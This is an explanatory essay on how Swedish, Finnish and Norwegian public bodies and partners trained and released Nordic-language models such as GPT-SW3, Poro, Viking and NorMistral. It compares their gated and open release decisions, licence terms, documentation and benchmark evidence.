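# Nordic public language models and how they were released

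## Why Nordic institutions train their own models, and what a release decision involves

Since 2022, publicly supported groups in Sweden, Finland and Norway have trained large language models for the Nordic languages and released them on different terms. AI Sweden, the Swedish national centre for applied AI, at first gave its GPT-SW3 models only to approved applicants, and later let anyone download them. The Finnish company Silo AI, the TurkuNLP research group and the University of Oslo published their models openly from the start, while the research centre NorwAI and the National Library of Norway attached restrictions to theirs.

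| Institution | What it is | Models | Supercomputer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Sweden | National centre for applied AI | GPT-SW3 | Berzelius, Linköping |
| Silo AI | Private Finnish AI company | Poro, Viking | LUMI, Kajaani |
| TurkuNLP | Research group at the University of Turku | Poro, Viking (with Silo AI) | LUMI |
| University of Oslo | State university; its Language Technology Group does the work | NorMistral, NorBLOOM | LUMI |
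| NorwAI | Research centre at NTNU, the technical university in Trondheim | NorGPT, NorwAI-Mistral, NorwAI-Magistral and others | Idun, NTNU's own cluster |
| National Library of Norway | State institution | Borealis | Olivia (Norwegian national machine) and LUMI |

These projects are public in different ways. *GPT-SW3* (Ekgren, Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues, 2023) lists contracts with Vinnova, the Swedish government's innovation agency, among the project's funding. The project's supercomputer is at a public university, but a private donor, the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, funded it (Linköping University, 2024). Silo AI was a private company, but it worked with a public university and used a public computer, LUMI. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a European public body, owns LUMI, and a consortium of eleven countries, including Finland, Norway and Sweden, hosts it. The University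 of Oslo used LUMI through Sigma2, which runs Norway's national research computing. NorwAI is based at a state university but gets some of its training text from media partners, including the private Schibsted group and the public broadcaster NRK.

The National Library comes closest to a plain state project. By law it collects and preserves what Norwegians publish. Brygfjeld, who advises the library on AI, reports in *Large Language Models for Norwegian Contexts* that the Norwegian parliament asked the library in the 2025 budget for language models that Norwegian society could use. Parliament set aside NOK 20 million for the library's organisation and in-house computing, and another NOK 20 million for computing through Sigma2. Brygfjeld calls these sums small compared with what the large technology firms spend.

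### What a language model consists of

A language model continues text. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

A language model calculates the probability of each possible next token using a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, the developer feeds text through the model and gradually adjusts these numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The learned numbers are called weights, though in everyday use "weights" and "parameters" are almost interchangeable. GPT-SW3 comes in sizes from 126 million to 40 billion parameters, Poro has 34 billion, and the first NorMistral models have about 7 billion. Developers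 also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, partway through training. Anyone with the weights and a modest amount of code can run the model and continue training it without the developer's involvement.

Training of this kind produces a base model. A base model may well respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in ordinary text. To make it behave like an assistant, developers use instruction tuning, which trains the model further on examples of requests paired with good answers. *NorwAI's Large Language Models* (Gulla, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports that 53 NTNU students spent three weeks writing nearly 5,000 such examples, most of them about Norwegian culture. Instruction tuning can make up for a much smaller model size. On a set of English-language tests, the instruction-tuned GPT-SW3 with 6.7 billion parameters averaged 0.451, just above the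 0.447 of the base model with 20 billion. Base models are mainly useful to developers, who can tune them for their own tasks.

### Why small languages get worse models

Recent models train on a trillion tokens or more, and most languages do not have that much text. Finnish has under six million native speakers, and a TurkuNLP collection drawn from web crawls and curated sources came to about 40 billion tokens. Developers can repeat the text during training, but Luukkonen, Burdge and colleagues (2024), in *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality*, cite an estimate that repetition loses value quickly after four passes and adds nothing after about forty. They saw signs of the shortage in TurkuNLP's earlier Finnish-only models, where the version with 8 billion parameters beat the one with 13 billion.

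A tokenizer built for English tends to split Finnish words into many small pieces, which makes each sentence slower and more expensive to process. Luukkonen and colleagues therefore built a new tokenizer on equal samples of Finnish, English and program code. They then trained Poro on all three, with Finnish making up about 13% of the training data.

Poro averaged 66.3 on the Finnish tests, well above Meta's Llama 33B (53.4) and Falcon 40B (42.6), which were both trained almost entirely on English. But the models trained only on Finnish scored below 50, so native-language training alone was not enough to match Llama.

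Ekgren and colleagues found a similar pattern for the Scandinavian languages. They measured perplexity per character, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability a model assigns to each character of unseen text. Lower is better, and 1 would be perfect prediction. Counting by character allows a fair comparison between models with different tokenizers. On Norwegian, the largest GPT-SW3 scored 1.93 and Falcon 40B scored 2.27. The gap was smaller on Swedish, at 1.92 against 2.02, where Falcon was trained on about a billion tokens. Falcon did better on English.

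All of these comparisons are between Nordic models and openly available models from 2023, so they do not show that a Nordic model beats the best commercial systems. Ekgren and colleagues conceded that the big companies' models already handled the Scandinavian languages reasonably well, and often better than a native model could. The case for public projects therefore has to rest on something besides quality.

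### Why public bodies stepped in

One reason Nordic institutions train their own models is to better represent their languages and populations. Gillblad (2023), in *GPT-SW3 Pre-release*, wrote that AI Sweden wanted a resource that represented the entire Swedish language and, by extension, the entire population. In an article that LUMI republished from the University of Oslo, Gina Aakre put Norwegian at 0.1% of ChatGPT's training text, although OpenAI has not fully disclosed that text. Andrey Kutuzov, an associate professor at Oslo, told Aakre that American models reproduce a more stereotyped division of jobs between men and women than Norway has, and that English turns of phrase appear in their Norwegian. This is plausible, but Kutuzov offered it as an illustration and gave no measurements. Representation is also a concern within Norway, where Brygfjeld warns that some Sami languages have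 too little digital text to train on at all. Sami makes up 0.155% of the Norwegian portion of NorwAI's latest corpus.

Another reason is control over data. Erik Velldal, who leads much of the Oslo work, gave Aakre the example of a hospital, which sends health records to a foreign company if it uses ChatGPT but can keep them in the building if it has its own copy of a model. Organisations that tried out GPT-SW3 similarly told AI Sweden that they wanted to modify the models and run them locally.

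That seems right, but it is an argument for having the weights of some good model, which need not be Nordic. NTNU, for example, runs NorwAI, Borealis and NorMistral models on its own cluster alongside OpenAI's gpt-oss and Chinese models such as Kimi and Qwen.

The remaining reason is independence from foreign firms. Brygfjeld asks whether Norway should depend entirely on technology companies on other continents, and cites how the Chinese model DeepSeek handles Chinese politics as a sign that such services adapt to the governments around them. Ekgren and colleagues worried about power and capital concentrating in the few companies able to build and serve these systems.

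It is less clear how much independence the projects have gained. Borealis builds on Google's Gemma 3, and NorwAI's newest model continues the training of Magistral, from the French company Mistral AI. Velldal (2024) reports in *Large Language Models at University of Oslo* that the Oslo model which started from Mistral's weights did better than those the group trained from scratch. Norwegian institutions have some protection, because a foreign firm cannot switch off a model they have already downloaded. But the next generation of Nordic models will depend on foreign firms continuing to publish their weights, unless somebody pays for training from scratch.

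### The parts of a release decision

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of release for AI models, instead of the usual two, open and closed. At the first level, the developer keeps everything in-house. The second is staged release, in which the developer widens access over time, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. At the third, users can reach the model through a website, and at the fourth, their own programs can send it requests through an interface. At the fifth, users can download the model, and at the sixth, the developer publishes everything, including the training data. More open releases let outsiders examine a model better but give its developer less control over what they do with it. Ekgren and colleagues cited Solaiman's paper when they explained their plans for GPT-SW3.

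The levels combine several choices that a developer can make separately: who may obtain the weights, what the licence allows them to do, which other materials to publish, and whether to run the model for other people.

Open weights are weights that anyone may download, whatever the licence permits. Under gated access, the developer gives the weights only to applicants it has approved. NorwAI, for instance, takes applications from organisations based in the Nordic countries and from students at Nordic universities. Solaiman considered gating unreliable for downloadable models, since an approved user can send the files to somebody else. She cited the image generator Stable Diffusion as an example of how quickly developers can lose control. Its weights leaked 12 days after its makers had opened a version that ran only on their own servers. She still thought gating had some value, because it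 makes casual sharing harder.

The other materials include training data, code, checkpoints and documentation. Data and documentation help outsiders see what a model has learned and where it may go wrong, while code and training settings let them repeat the work. The European Open Source AI Index's *GPT-SW3* (2026) page has separate entries for data, weights, code, documentation and licence, so a model can do well on one and badly on another. Deciding to publish the data can also affect what a model is trained on. Luukkonen and colleagues wanted to share Poro's training data, so they left out e-books and periodicals from the National Library of Finland that copyright barred them from passing on. This cut their Finnish text from about 40 billion tokens to 32 billion.

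Who can use a model in practice depends on hosting. Gulla and colleagues recommend a graphics card with 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory for their models of about 7 billion parameters, and their largest model needs around 115 gigabytes spread over several cards. A school or a small municipality is unlikely to have that hardware. Solaiman (2025), in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, separates availability from accessibility because people may be free to download a model but lack the hardware or the interface to use it. Someone other than the maker can host the model for them, as NTNU does by serving Oslo's and the National Library's models from Idun.

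Publishing the weights is the only one of these choices that a developer cannot undo. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it for every user at once, or withdraw it, but a developer cannot change or delete copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), platforms such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but determined ones can find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Users can also remove any safeguards by training the model further.

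### What a licence can and cannot do

The licence sets out what people may lawfully do with a model's weights once they have them. The simplest one in the Nordic cases is the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License, Version 2.0* (2004), usually called Apache 2.0. It was written for ordinary software and lets anyone use, change, sell and pass on the work, which comes "as is", without a warranty. Those who pass it on must include the licence, mark the files they changed and keep the notices that credit the original makers.

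Apache 2.0 is an open-source licence. The usual test for that term is the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006). Two of its ten criteria matter most for the Nordic models. A licence may not discriminate against any person or group, so it could not be limited to Nordic users. It also may not keep anyone from using the work in a particular field, such as business or genetic research, so it could not allow research use only.

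The Open Source Initiative has since written a separate, stricter definition for AI. It requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot share, but they must describe it. A model released only as weights under Apache 2.0 would therefore have an open-source licence but would not meet the definition of open-source AI.

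The RAIL Initiative, which promotes Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs), describes them as a family of licences that share a model but forbid a list of uses. One subfamily, OpenRAIL, allows free commercial use outside that list, while other RAILs can be much stricter, even limiting use to research. The use restrictions still apply when others adapt the model, so a company that tunes a RAIL-licensed model into a commercial chatbot must repeat the same prohibitions in its contracts with customers. The RAIL Initiative says that RAILs are not open-source licences as the Open Source Initiative defines them, because they restrict use.

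A prohibition in a licence gives the licensor a right to act after a breach, but it does not change what the weights can do. The RAIL Initiative suggests writing to the user first, then asking the hosting platform to remove the offending version, and going to court as a last resort. The threat of enforcement probably has some effect on companies, which have lawyers and reputations to protect. It has much less effect on an anonymous user with a copy on a private machine, because the licensor may never hear about the breach.

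## GPT-SW3: screened applicants first, open download later

GPT-SW3 is a family of six models with up to 40 billion parameters. AI Sweden built it with RISE, a group of state-owned research institutes, and the media and language arm of WASP, a research programme funded by the Wallenberg foundation. Ekgren and colleagues collected about 1.2 terabytes of training text, or some 320 billion tokens. The text was 40% English and 26% Swedish, and the rest was mostly Norwegian, Danish, Icelandic and program code. They trained the models on 160 of Berzelius's graphics processors. The largest model took about 280,000 processor-hours, according to *Building GPT-SW3*, a set of slides from November 2023 by Sahlgren, AI Sweden's head of language research. That is roughly ten weeks if all 160 processors ran without a break.

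AI Sweden had also restricted access to an earlier version. In December 2021 it presented a Swedish-only model with 3.5 billion parameters, and in *What would you do with a large, generative language model?* (2022) it invited partner organisations to test the model and report back. The same announcement included plans for a successor with up to 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3.

### Why AI Sweden screened applicants

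When the restricted pre-release began on 23 January 2023, Gillblad gave several reasons for caution. People could use the models to write hateful, offensive or misleading text. The models might contain sensitive information and biases from their training text, and they needed so much computing power that few people could run them. Gillblad said developers could learn to reduce these problems only by trying the models on real tasks and sharing the results.

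Of these reasons, the risk of misuse most clearly supports choosing between applicants. Screening does not make a model less biased, and the need for expensive hardware already limits who can run it. Screening partly protects sensitive information, since fewer copies of the weights mean fewer people trying to extract personal details from them. By November, *Open release of GPT-SW3* (Sahlgren, 2023) listed only two aims: finding problems in the models' behaviour and minimising the risk of adversarial use.

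The worry about hateful text had a basis in the training data, which included Flashback and Familjeliv, two Swedish discussion forums. Conversational text made up about a fifth of the Swedish part. *Building a Swedish Open-Domain Conversational Language Model* (2021), which describes a chatbot trained on Flashback, had already warned of toxic content there. In the model card, the public description that accompanies the weights, AI Sweden warned that GPT-SW3 may produce hateful, abusive or violent language.

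On personal data, the card is harder to reconcile with Gillblad's post. The card states that none of the released files contain personally identifiable information, while Gillblad wrote that the models may contain sensitive information. A weights file holds no readable documents, but language models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training text, so Gillblad's description seems safer.

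### How the screening worked

AI Sweden's *GPT-SW3 license* set out the conditions. It was a modified RAIL, adapted from the licence of the multilingual model BLOOM. The formal licensor was Lindholmen Science Park, which hosts AI Sweden.

Applicants had to belong to a Nordic company, university or public body, give an email address there, and briefly describe their intended uses or research questions. Individuals also had to point to something they had recently made, such as an article, a program or a blog post. AI Sweden reviewed each application by hand. It added the accounts of approved applicants to a private Hugging Face repository, where they could download the weights.

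Approved users also had to give AI Sweden feedback and agree to share that feedback openly with other language researchers and developers. Anyone who passed the model on, or built a service on it, had to make sure that every third party accepted the licence, keep records of this and report those third parties to AI Sweden. The Nordic access policy applied to the third parties too. These terms would have made a public chatbot nearly impossible, because its operator would have had to report everyone who used it.

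The licence also listed 13 forbidden uses. Some were abuse, such as harassment, impersonation and spreading provable falsehoods to harm others. The list also ruled out giving medical advice, making fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights, and generating information for law enforcement, courts and asylum cases, all of which a well-meaning public body might want to do. Users had to disclose that any generated text came from a machine.

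In another clause, AI Sweden reserved the right to restrict the model remotely and to update it electronically. It had no evident means of doing so, because the release consisted of the weights, a configuration file and the tokenizer's files, which users ran on their own machines.

A German researcher studying how language models describe immigrants and a scholar of Swedish at an American university would both have failed the first condition. AI Sweden could admit such people case by case but didn't have to. The rule makes more sense as a way of finding testers who work with Nordic languages than as a safeguard, since you can tell little from an employer's location about whether someone will misuse a model. In March, Lindholmen Science Park was still appealing for more companies to join (*Sweden's first truly large-scale generative language model*, 2023).

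Screening restricted access to GPT-SW3's weights, but some of the model's output still reached the public. Between October 2022 and January 2023, visitors to an art exhibition in Stockholm held more than 7,000 conversations with the model through a chatbot called Klara.

### What the pre-release could show

In the May 2023 version of their paper, Ekgren and colleagues called the restricted pre-release a compromise between openness and caution, and said they intended to move to a completely open release. The final version, published in May 2024, reports that the restricted phase lasted approximately six months and "showed no significant flaws or adversarial effects". According to AI Sweden's announcements, the phase ran from 23 January to 16 November 2023, nearly ten months. Perhaps the authors counted only the months in which they gathered feedback, but they do not explain the difference.

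The result is hard to judge because AI Sweden published little of the evidence. Sahlgren wrote that user feedback had made an open release the natural next step, but did not say how many users there were or what problems they reported. The paper's account of the release also omits these details. Sahlgren's slides include two favourable comments from participants, neither of which describes a test. One participant thanks AI Sweden for democratising language models, and the other expects models that run on an organisation's own premises to become very important.

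If none of a model's *n* users misuses it, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true rate of misuse at about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. With 100 users, the rate among similar people could still be as high as 3%. That limit assumes that AI Sweden would have noticed misuse, and it holds only for people like those in the trial, who had given their names and employers and accepted a list of forbidden uses. Somebody who wants to flood a forum with abuse is unlikely to apply for access, and even less likely to report the abuse in a feedback form. The trial could therefore reveal faults that cooperative users run into, such as poor answers, but almost nothing about adversarial use.

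AI Sweden could have measured harmful output directly. *Measuring Harmful Representations in Scandinavian Language Models* (2022) tested Danish, Norwegian and Swedish models by having them complete sentences about women and men. It took 20 completions for each sentence and counted the harmful ones using a lexicon of hurtful words. It also ran the sentences through an automatic toxicity rater, which was more lenient in Swedish than in English. The method would have needed adapting to GPT-SW3, but it would have produced figures that outsiders could check. Ekgren and colleagues instead evaluated the model using perplexity and English-language tests.

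A separate validation project ran from September 2022 to September 2024 with SEK 6.1 million from Vinnova. Its partners included the health authority Region Halland, the hospital Sahlgrenska, the government agency Tillväxtverket and the insurer Länsförsäkringar (Sahlgren, 2022). Many organisations lacked the staff and hardware to run a model themselves, so AI Sweden's *GPT-SW3 validation project* planned to offer them a web page and a programming interface. They tried the model on tasks such as summarising and categorising text.

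The project's members reported on Vinnova's website that several partners had found possible uses but had also met legal obstacles, technical constraints and "limited performance compared to other models". These admissions are fairly credible because they come from people with an interest in the project's success. They also suggest that "no significant flaws" meant no flaws serious enough to stop the release, though Ekgren and colleagues do not say what would have been serious enough.

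### Whether the gate kept anything out of reach

Screening applicants does little to prevent misuse if those rejected can get an equally useful model elsewhere, as they could for English. Ekgren and colleagues ran 13 English-language tests without giving the models any worked examples. The largest GPT-SW3 averaged 0.497, compared with 0.516 for OpenAI's GPT-3 DaVinci and 0.489 for GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model. They caution that the models differ too much in size and training data for a strict comparison.

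GPT-NeoX is also a better comparison than DaVinci for judging the risk of misuse. Anyone could already download GPT-NeoX, whereas OpenAI ran DaVinci on its own servers and could cut off abusive customers.

For Swedish, the evidence is perplexity per character, where lower is better. GPT-SW3 scored 1.924, Falcon 40B 2.019 and GPT-NeoX 2.381. The base-2 logarithm of each score gives the average number of bits the model needs to encode a character. GPT-SW3 needed 0.944 bits, about 7% fewer than Falcon's 1.014 and about 25% fewer than GPT-NeoX. Falcon was only slightly better at Swedish than the GPT-SW3 model with 1.3 billion parameters, which had a perplexity of 2.067.

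When the pre-release began in January 2023, GPT-SW3 had a larger lead over downloadable models, such as GPT-NeoX, than it did after Falcon 40B came out in May. The case for screening applicants was therefore stronger in January than it was by the summer.

Perplexity is only indirect evidence about misuse, though, because it measures how well a model predicts existing text. It does not show whether the model will write propaganda on request, whether readers would believe the result, or what a thousand such texts would cost. Falcon might well write a passable threatening letter in Swedish despite its worse score. To settle the matter, someone would have to request harmful Swedish text from each model and have Swedish speakers rate it. Without that test, my best guess from the available figures is that GPT-SW3 adds a modest risk, since an abuser would get somewhat more fluent Swedish on a private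 machine.

### The open licence

On 16 November 2023 AI Sweden let anyone download the models, change them and build commercial products on them. It had uploaded a new licence, the LLM AI Model License Agreement (2023), the day before. The licence is quite different from Apache 2.0, although Ekgren and colleagues call it "a slightly modified version of the Apache 2 license".

| | First licence, January 2023 | Open licence, November 2023 |
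|---|---|---|
| Who may have the weights | Approved Nordic applicants, with case-by-case exceptions | Anyone |
| Commercial use | No explicit ban, but AI Sweden described the phase as being for research | Allowed |
| Forbidden uses | A list of 13 | A separate use policy |
| Feedback to AI Sweden | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Reporting third parties | Compulsory | No such duty |
| Credit | Keep existing notices | Commercial users must credit AI Sweden, RISE and WASP conspicuously |
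| Changes to the terms | Allowed, with 30 days' notice | Allowed, with 30 days' notice of substantial changes |

A company that builds a product on GPT-SW3 takes on a legal risk that it would not have with Apache 2.0, which grants a perpetual and irrevocable copyright licence. Under the GPT-SW3 licence, Lindholmen Science Park can end the agreement if a user breaks its terms, or if it considers this necessary for safety or to comply with a law or guideline. The user must then delete every copy. Lindholmen can also change the terms at its sole discretion, and anyone who keeps using the model accepts the new ones. Its liability to a user is capped at €500 or whatever the user paid in the previous year, whichever is less, so the cap for a free download is zero.

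Lindholmen Science Park's *GPT-SW3 Model Guidelines and Use Policies* lists the forbidden uses. Some restrictions are looser than in the first licence. The ban on medical advice became a ban on practising medicine without proper qualifications, which is more practical for a health authority. Other restrictions are broader. The new policy prohibits spreading any misinformation, whereas the first licence prohibited provable falsehoods meant to harm others.

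The policy also forbids users to process personal or sensitive information "without explicit consent and legal rights". Read literally, this would require a hospital to get each patient's consent before using the model to summarise their records, even where data protection law provides another legal basis. Yet AI Sweden's launch announcement advertised clear licensing terms and gave Region Halland's work on summarising medical records as an example of how organisations use language models.

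Outside reviewers do not treat the licence as open source. ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalogue of software licences, files it under "Proprietary Free". The European Open Source AI Index classes it as a modified RAIL without the Open Source Initiative's approval. The index wrongly lists no peer-reviewed paper for GPT-SW3, but it seems right in substance about the licence, because the restrictions also apply to later users. AI Sweden added to the confusion by leaving old text in its model cards. The card for *gpt-sw3-1.3b-instruct* still includes an instruction to log in because the repository is private.

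### The argument about power

Ekgren and colleagues end their paper by arguing more broadly for openness. They consider the debate about apocalyptic risks from language models "poorly nuanced and greatly exaggerated" and see the concentration of power in a few companies as the more realistic danger. They also expect people to have inflated hopes for models that outsiders cannot examine, and think that open national projects counteract both problems.

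They assert the point about apocalyptic risk without arguing for it. It also has little bearing on screening applicants, which AI Sweden had justified by citing more ordinary harms such as hateful text. The point about power is more relevant, but it depends on people using the models. A model that test partners find weaker than its rivals will not take much business from large companies. It may still help indirectly by giving Swedish researchers experience in building models, a benefit AI Sweden has since cited.

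AI Sweden used the GPT-SW3 base models to translate instruction data into the Nordic languages, and later built a Swedish–English translation model from them. Nobody appears to have documented a case of misuse, but this is weak evidence of safety because generated text carries no mark that investigators could use to trace it to GPT-SW3.

### How AI Sweden released later models

In May 2024, AI Sweden released its next four models together on Hugging Face, without announcing another screening phase (AI Sweden, 2024). They were the translation model, a text-analysis model based on Meta's RoBERTa, a legal model called Tyr, and a Scandinavian adaptation of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. AI Sweden left any safeguards to the organisations that used the models and offered no technical support. Sahlgren said the team would now adapt other developers' open models for specific needs and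 join European partners to train large models from scratch.

OpenEuroLLM, a European project of 20 organisations including AI Sweden, has received 10 million processor-hours, according to AI Sweden's *Impact report 2025*. That is about 36 times what the largest GPT-SW3 model used, though the processors are different.

AI Sweden now also argues for a stricter standard of openness. In AI Sweden's *Unique language model expertise strengthens Swedish and European independence* (2025), Sahlgren argues that some users need to know what a model was trained on, as well as being able to run it on their own servers. GPT-SW3 only partly meets this standard, because AI Sweden listed the sources of its training text but said it would not distribute the dataset. AI Sweden has also engaged with large companies. It tested OpenAI's open models before their release and quotes Sahlgren welcoming them as a good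 fit with its own approach.

In February 2026 the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation announced Sweden's next national model, a separate project from GPT-SW3 (*New Initiative Aims to Give Sweden Its Own Large-Scale AI Language Model*, 2026). WASP will provide up to SEK 40 million, and the model will be trained on Berzelius. Authors, book publishers and news organisations are contributing edited text. The foundation promises to safeguard copyright but gave no release terms. NAISS (2026), the national academic computing body, contrasted the project with its own commitment to fully open models trained on freely available data, so the new model may well come with restrictions.

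## Poro, Viking and NorMistral: open release of models trained on LUMI

Silo AI and TurkuNLP published Poro 34B on 12 November 2023, when it was only 30% of the way through its training. This was four days before AI Sweden opened GPT-SW3 to everyone. Anyone could download Poro under Apache 2.0, without applying or agreeing to a list of forbidden uses. The University of Oslo's Language Technology Group (LTG) soon released Norwegian models on the same terms. LTG has kept to Apache 2.0, but Silo AI built its next version of Poro on Meta's Llama and had to accept Meta's licence.

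| Model | Release | Starting weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poro 34B | Checkpoints from November 2023 | None | Apache 2.0 |
| NorMistral-7B-warm | By April 2024 | Mistral 7B | Apache 2.0 |
| NorMistral-7B-scratch, NorBLOOM-7B | By April 2024 | None | Apache 2.0 |
| Viking 7B | Checkpoints April 2024, finished May 2024 | None | Apache 2.0 |
| Viking 13B and 33B | Checkpoints April 2024, finished later | None | Apache 2.0 |
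| NorMistral-11B | By December 2024 | Mistral Nemo 12B | Apache 2.0 |
| Poro 2 8B and 70B | 2025 | Llama 3.1 | Meta's Llama licences |
| Poro 2 8B Long | August 2026 | Poro 2 8B | Meta's Llama licence |

### Publishing Poro during its training

Silo AI and TurkuNLP began training Poro in September 2023 together with HPLT, an EU-funded project that collects text and builds language models. Silo AI's *Poro* (2023) announced that they would publish checkpoints throughout training for researchers who could not afford to train a large model themselves. Silo AI's *Poro 34B Model Card* gives the interval as roughly 100 billion tokens, or about ten checkpoints over the full trillion tokens. They had released five by the end of November.

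Few university groups could produce such a series of models, because training on a trillion tokens takes about 66 days on 512 GPUs at the speed Luukkonen and colleagues report.

Researchers can run the same test on a series of checkpoints to see when a model gained or lost an ability. Luukkonen and colleagues did this for Finnish. After 100 billion tokens, only about 13 billion of them Finnish, Poro beat the best of TurkuNLP's Finnish-only models, which had trained on 300 billion. This suggests that the English and code in Poro's training data helped its Finnish from early on.

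The Oslo group tested copies of NorMistral-11B saved during training. *Small Languages, Big Models* (Samuel, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model's score on a Norwegian reading test fell from 76.5 to 69.3 in the first sixth of training and recovered only at the end, to 76.7. Over the same period, its score on a Norwegian general-knowledge quiz rose from 47.4 to 63.7. A comparison of only the starting and finished models would have missed the temporary drop in reading.

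Silo AI said the Poro checkpoints were intended for academic and industry research and were unsuitable for a live product without further training and testing. According to the model card, Poro may also produce inaccurate or prejudiced text. These warnings are not binding, because the Apache 2.0 license allows a company to use even the 30% checkpoint in a chatbot without further training or testing.

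### Whether Viking was the first open Nordic model

Viking covers Danish, Finnish, Icelandic, Norwegian and Swedish, as well as English and code. The partners trained it in three sizes on 2 trillion tokens, twice as many as Poro. Silo AI's *Viking 7B/13B/33B* (2024) announced the first checkpoints on 4 April 2024. By 15 May, the 7B model was complete, the 13B model was 85% complete and the 33B model was 65% complete. Silo AI announced the finished 33B model in a later, undated post.

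Silo AI's May announcement, *Viking 7B* (2024), is subtitled "The First Open LLM for the Nordic Languages". This is wrong by Silo AI's own use of "open", since the same post lists GPT-SW3 among the "other open models" that Viking outperformed. GPT-SW3, which covers Swedish, Norwegian, Danish and Icelandic, had been open for download for six months by then.

Viking seems to have been the first model under an open-source licence to cover all five Nordic national languages, since GPT-SW3 was not trained for Finnish and its licence is not open source. Silo AI also wrote of "all Nordic languages", which overlooks Faroese and the Sámi languages.

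### Sovereignty, access and trust

Silo AI gave much the same reasons in each announcement: European digital sovereignty, wider access to language models, and transparency. Peter Sarlin, its chief executive, described multilingual models as part of Europe's digital infrastructure in TNW's *LLMs ‘for all official EU languages’ on horizon for Finnish startup* (2024). TurkuNLP's Sampo Pyysalo led the project that gave the partners their time on LUMI. As LUMI describes it, the project had similar aims, including "transparent and trustworthy European AI".

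Silo AI also had a commercial interest in releasing the models openly. Both Viking announcements from spring 2024 direct readers to SiloGen, its paid platform for custom language models. Poro and Viking are base models that need tuning for most uses, so every organisation that adopted one became a possible customer. In *Europe’s Open Language Model Family Poro Extends Checkpoints, Languages and Modalities* (2023), Silo AI hoped that openness would add to the trust it had built with "partners and clients alike". This commercial interest doesn't make its public reasons insincere, but Silo AI would probably have wanted an open release whatever the public benefit, so its enthusiasm is not much evidence of that benefit.

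AMD, the American chip company, bought Silo AI in August 2024, three months after the release of Viking 7B. The sale looks awkward because Silo AI had campaigned for European sovereignty, but it also supports the case for open weights. The Apache 2.0 licence is irrevocable, so European users could keep running and changing Poro and Viking whatever AMD decided.

The licence could not keep the company's expertise under European ownership. AMD has its own reason to continue publishing. It makes LUMI's graphics processors, but most open-source training software was written mainly for its rival Nvidia's. An open model with a published recipe shows other developers that AMD's chips work.

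Viking 33B is open for anyone to download, but it has not gained many users. Its Hugging Face page showed 292 downloads in a month, compared with 4,541 for NorMistral-11B. These counts are crude, and a smaller model also takes much less computing power to run.

### What the developers wrote about misuse

Silo AI's announcements of Poro and Viking do not mention misuse, but Luukkonen and colleagues do in a short ethics statement. They acknowledge that making powerful generative models more available could do harm, but believe that for Poro "the positives clearly outweigh the negatives". They then discuss biased or false output, energy use and catastrophic harm. On catastrophic harm, they argue that a model of Poro's size and training is not at the frontier and adds no new classes of risk.

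That argument is convincing about catastrophic risks, but it does not address hateful or misleading text, which was AI Sweden's reason for caution. A model can make an existing problem worse without creating a new class of risk.

Poro's developers gave several models 50 recent Finnish news headlines and had each model write five texts per headline. GPT-4 then compared each text with Poro's twice, with the order switched, and a model won only if GPT-4 chose its text both times. Llama 33B and MPT 30B, both mainly English models, won 2% and 11% of their comparisons with Poro. TurkuNLP's earlier FinGPT 13B won 53%.

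Poro wrote far better Finnish than the English-centred models, but no better than FinGPT, which was already openly available. Someone who wanted to flood a Finnish forum with fake news therefore gained little fluency from Poro. The test is only indirect evidence about abuse, because it used ordinary news and thesis titles and an automatic judge. It also does not show whether FinGPT should have had more scrutiny.

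LTG wrote even less. In *normistral-7b-warm*, it warns that the model can generate harmful text after inappropriate prompts and is primarily for research, but does not discuss whether this could justify limiting access. Samuel and colleagues' limitations section covers undisclosed training data, computing costs and limited testing in Sámi, but not misuse.

### What stayed unpublished

Poro's documentation is unusually complete. The model card lists each dataset, its share of the total and how many times the model was trained on it. The partners also published their training code and test results for each checkpoint. They left out the Finnish library texts, and also left out a collection of English books because of its copyright status.

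Viking's documentation is much thinner. *Viking 33B*, the model card published under the partners' shared Hugging Face name, LumiOpen, says that full details of the dataset "will be published soon", but they were still unpublished in March 2026. The European Open Source AI Index's *Viking* (2026) lists three data sources (SlimPajama, StarCoder and mC4) but reports finding no exact account of the data, no paper and no details of the training code. The model card does name the training software, a customised version of Megatron-DeepSpeed. It still describes Viking 33B as partially trained, although it offers a checkpoint at the full 2 trillion tokens.

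Silo AI called both the Poro and Viking families "fully open source", which is close to true for Poro. Viking would fail the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI despite its licence, because outsiders cannot tell how much Icelandic text or what kind of Swedish text it was trained on. Silo AI delivered the transparency it promised mostly by releasing checkpoints.

### How Poro 2 came under Meta's licence

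For Poro 2, the team turned to continual pretraining, the further training of an existing model on new text. In *Continued Pretraining*, Zosa, Luoma and colleagues (2025) compared possible starting models and found that how good a model's English was before this training best predicted how good its Finnish would be afterward. They chose Llama 3.1 because its English was excellent and it came in both a small and a large size.

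On a Finnish test of chat answers, Poro 2 8B tied with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which is almost nine times larger.

Building on Llama also determined the licence. Anyone who adapts Llama has to pass on Meta's terms, so Silo AI and TurkuNLP could not release the result under Apache 2.0. Meta's licence forbids certain uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta. Zosa and colleagues wrote that Apache 2.0 and MIT, another permissive licence, have the fewest restrictions, while Llama's terms may limit what developers can do with a model or its outputs.

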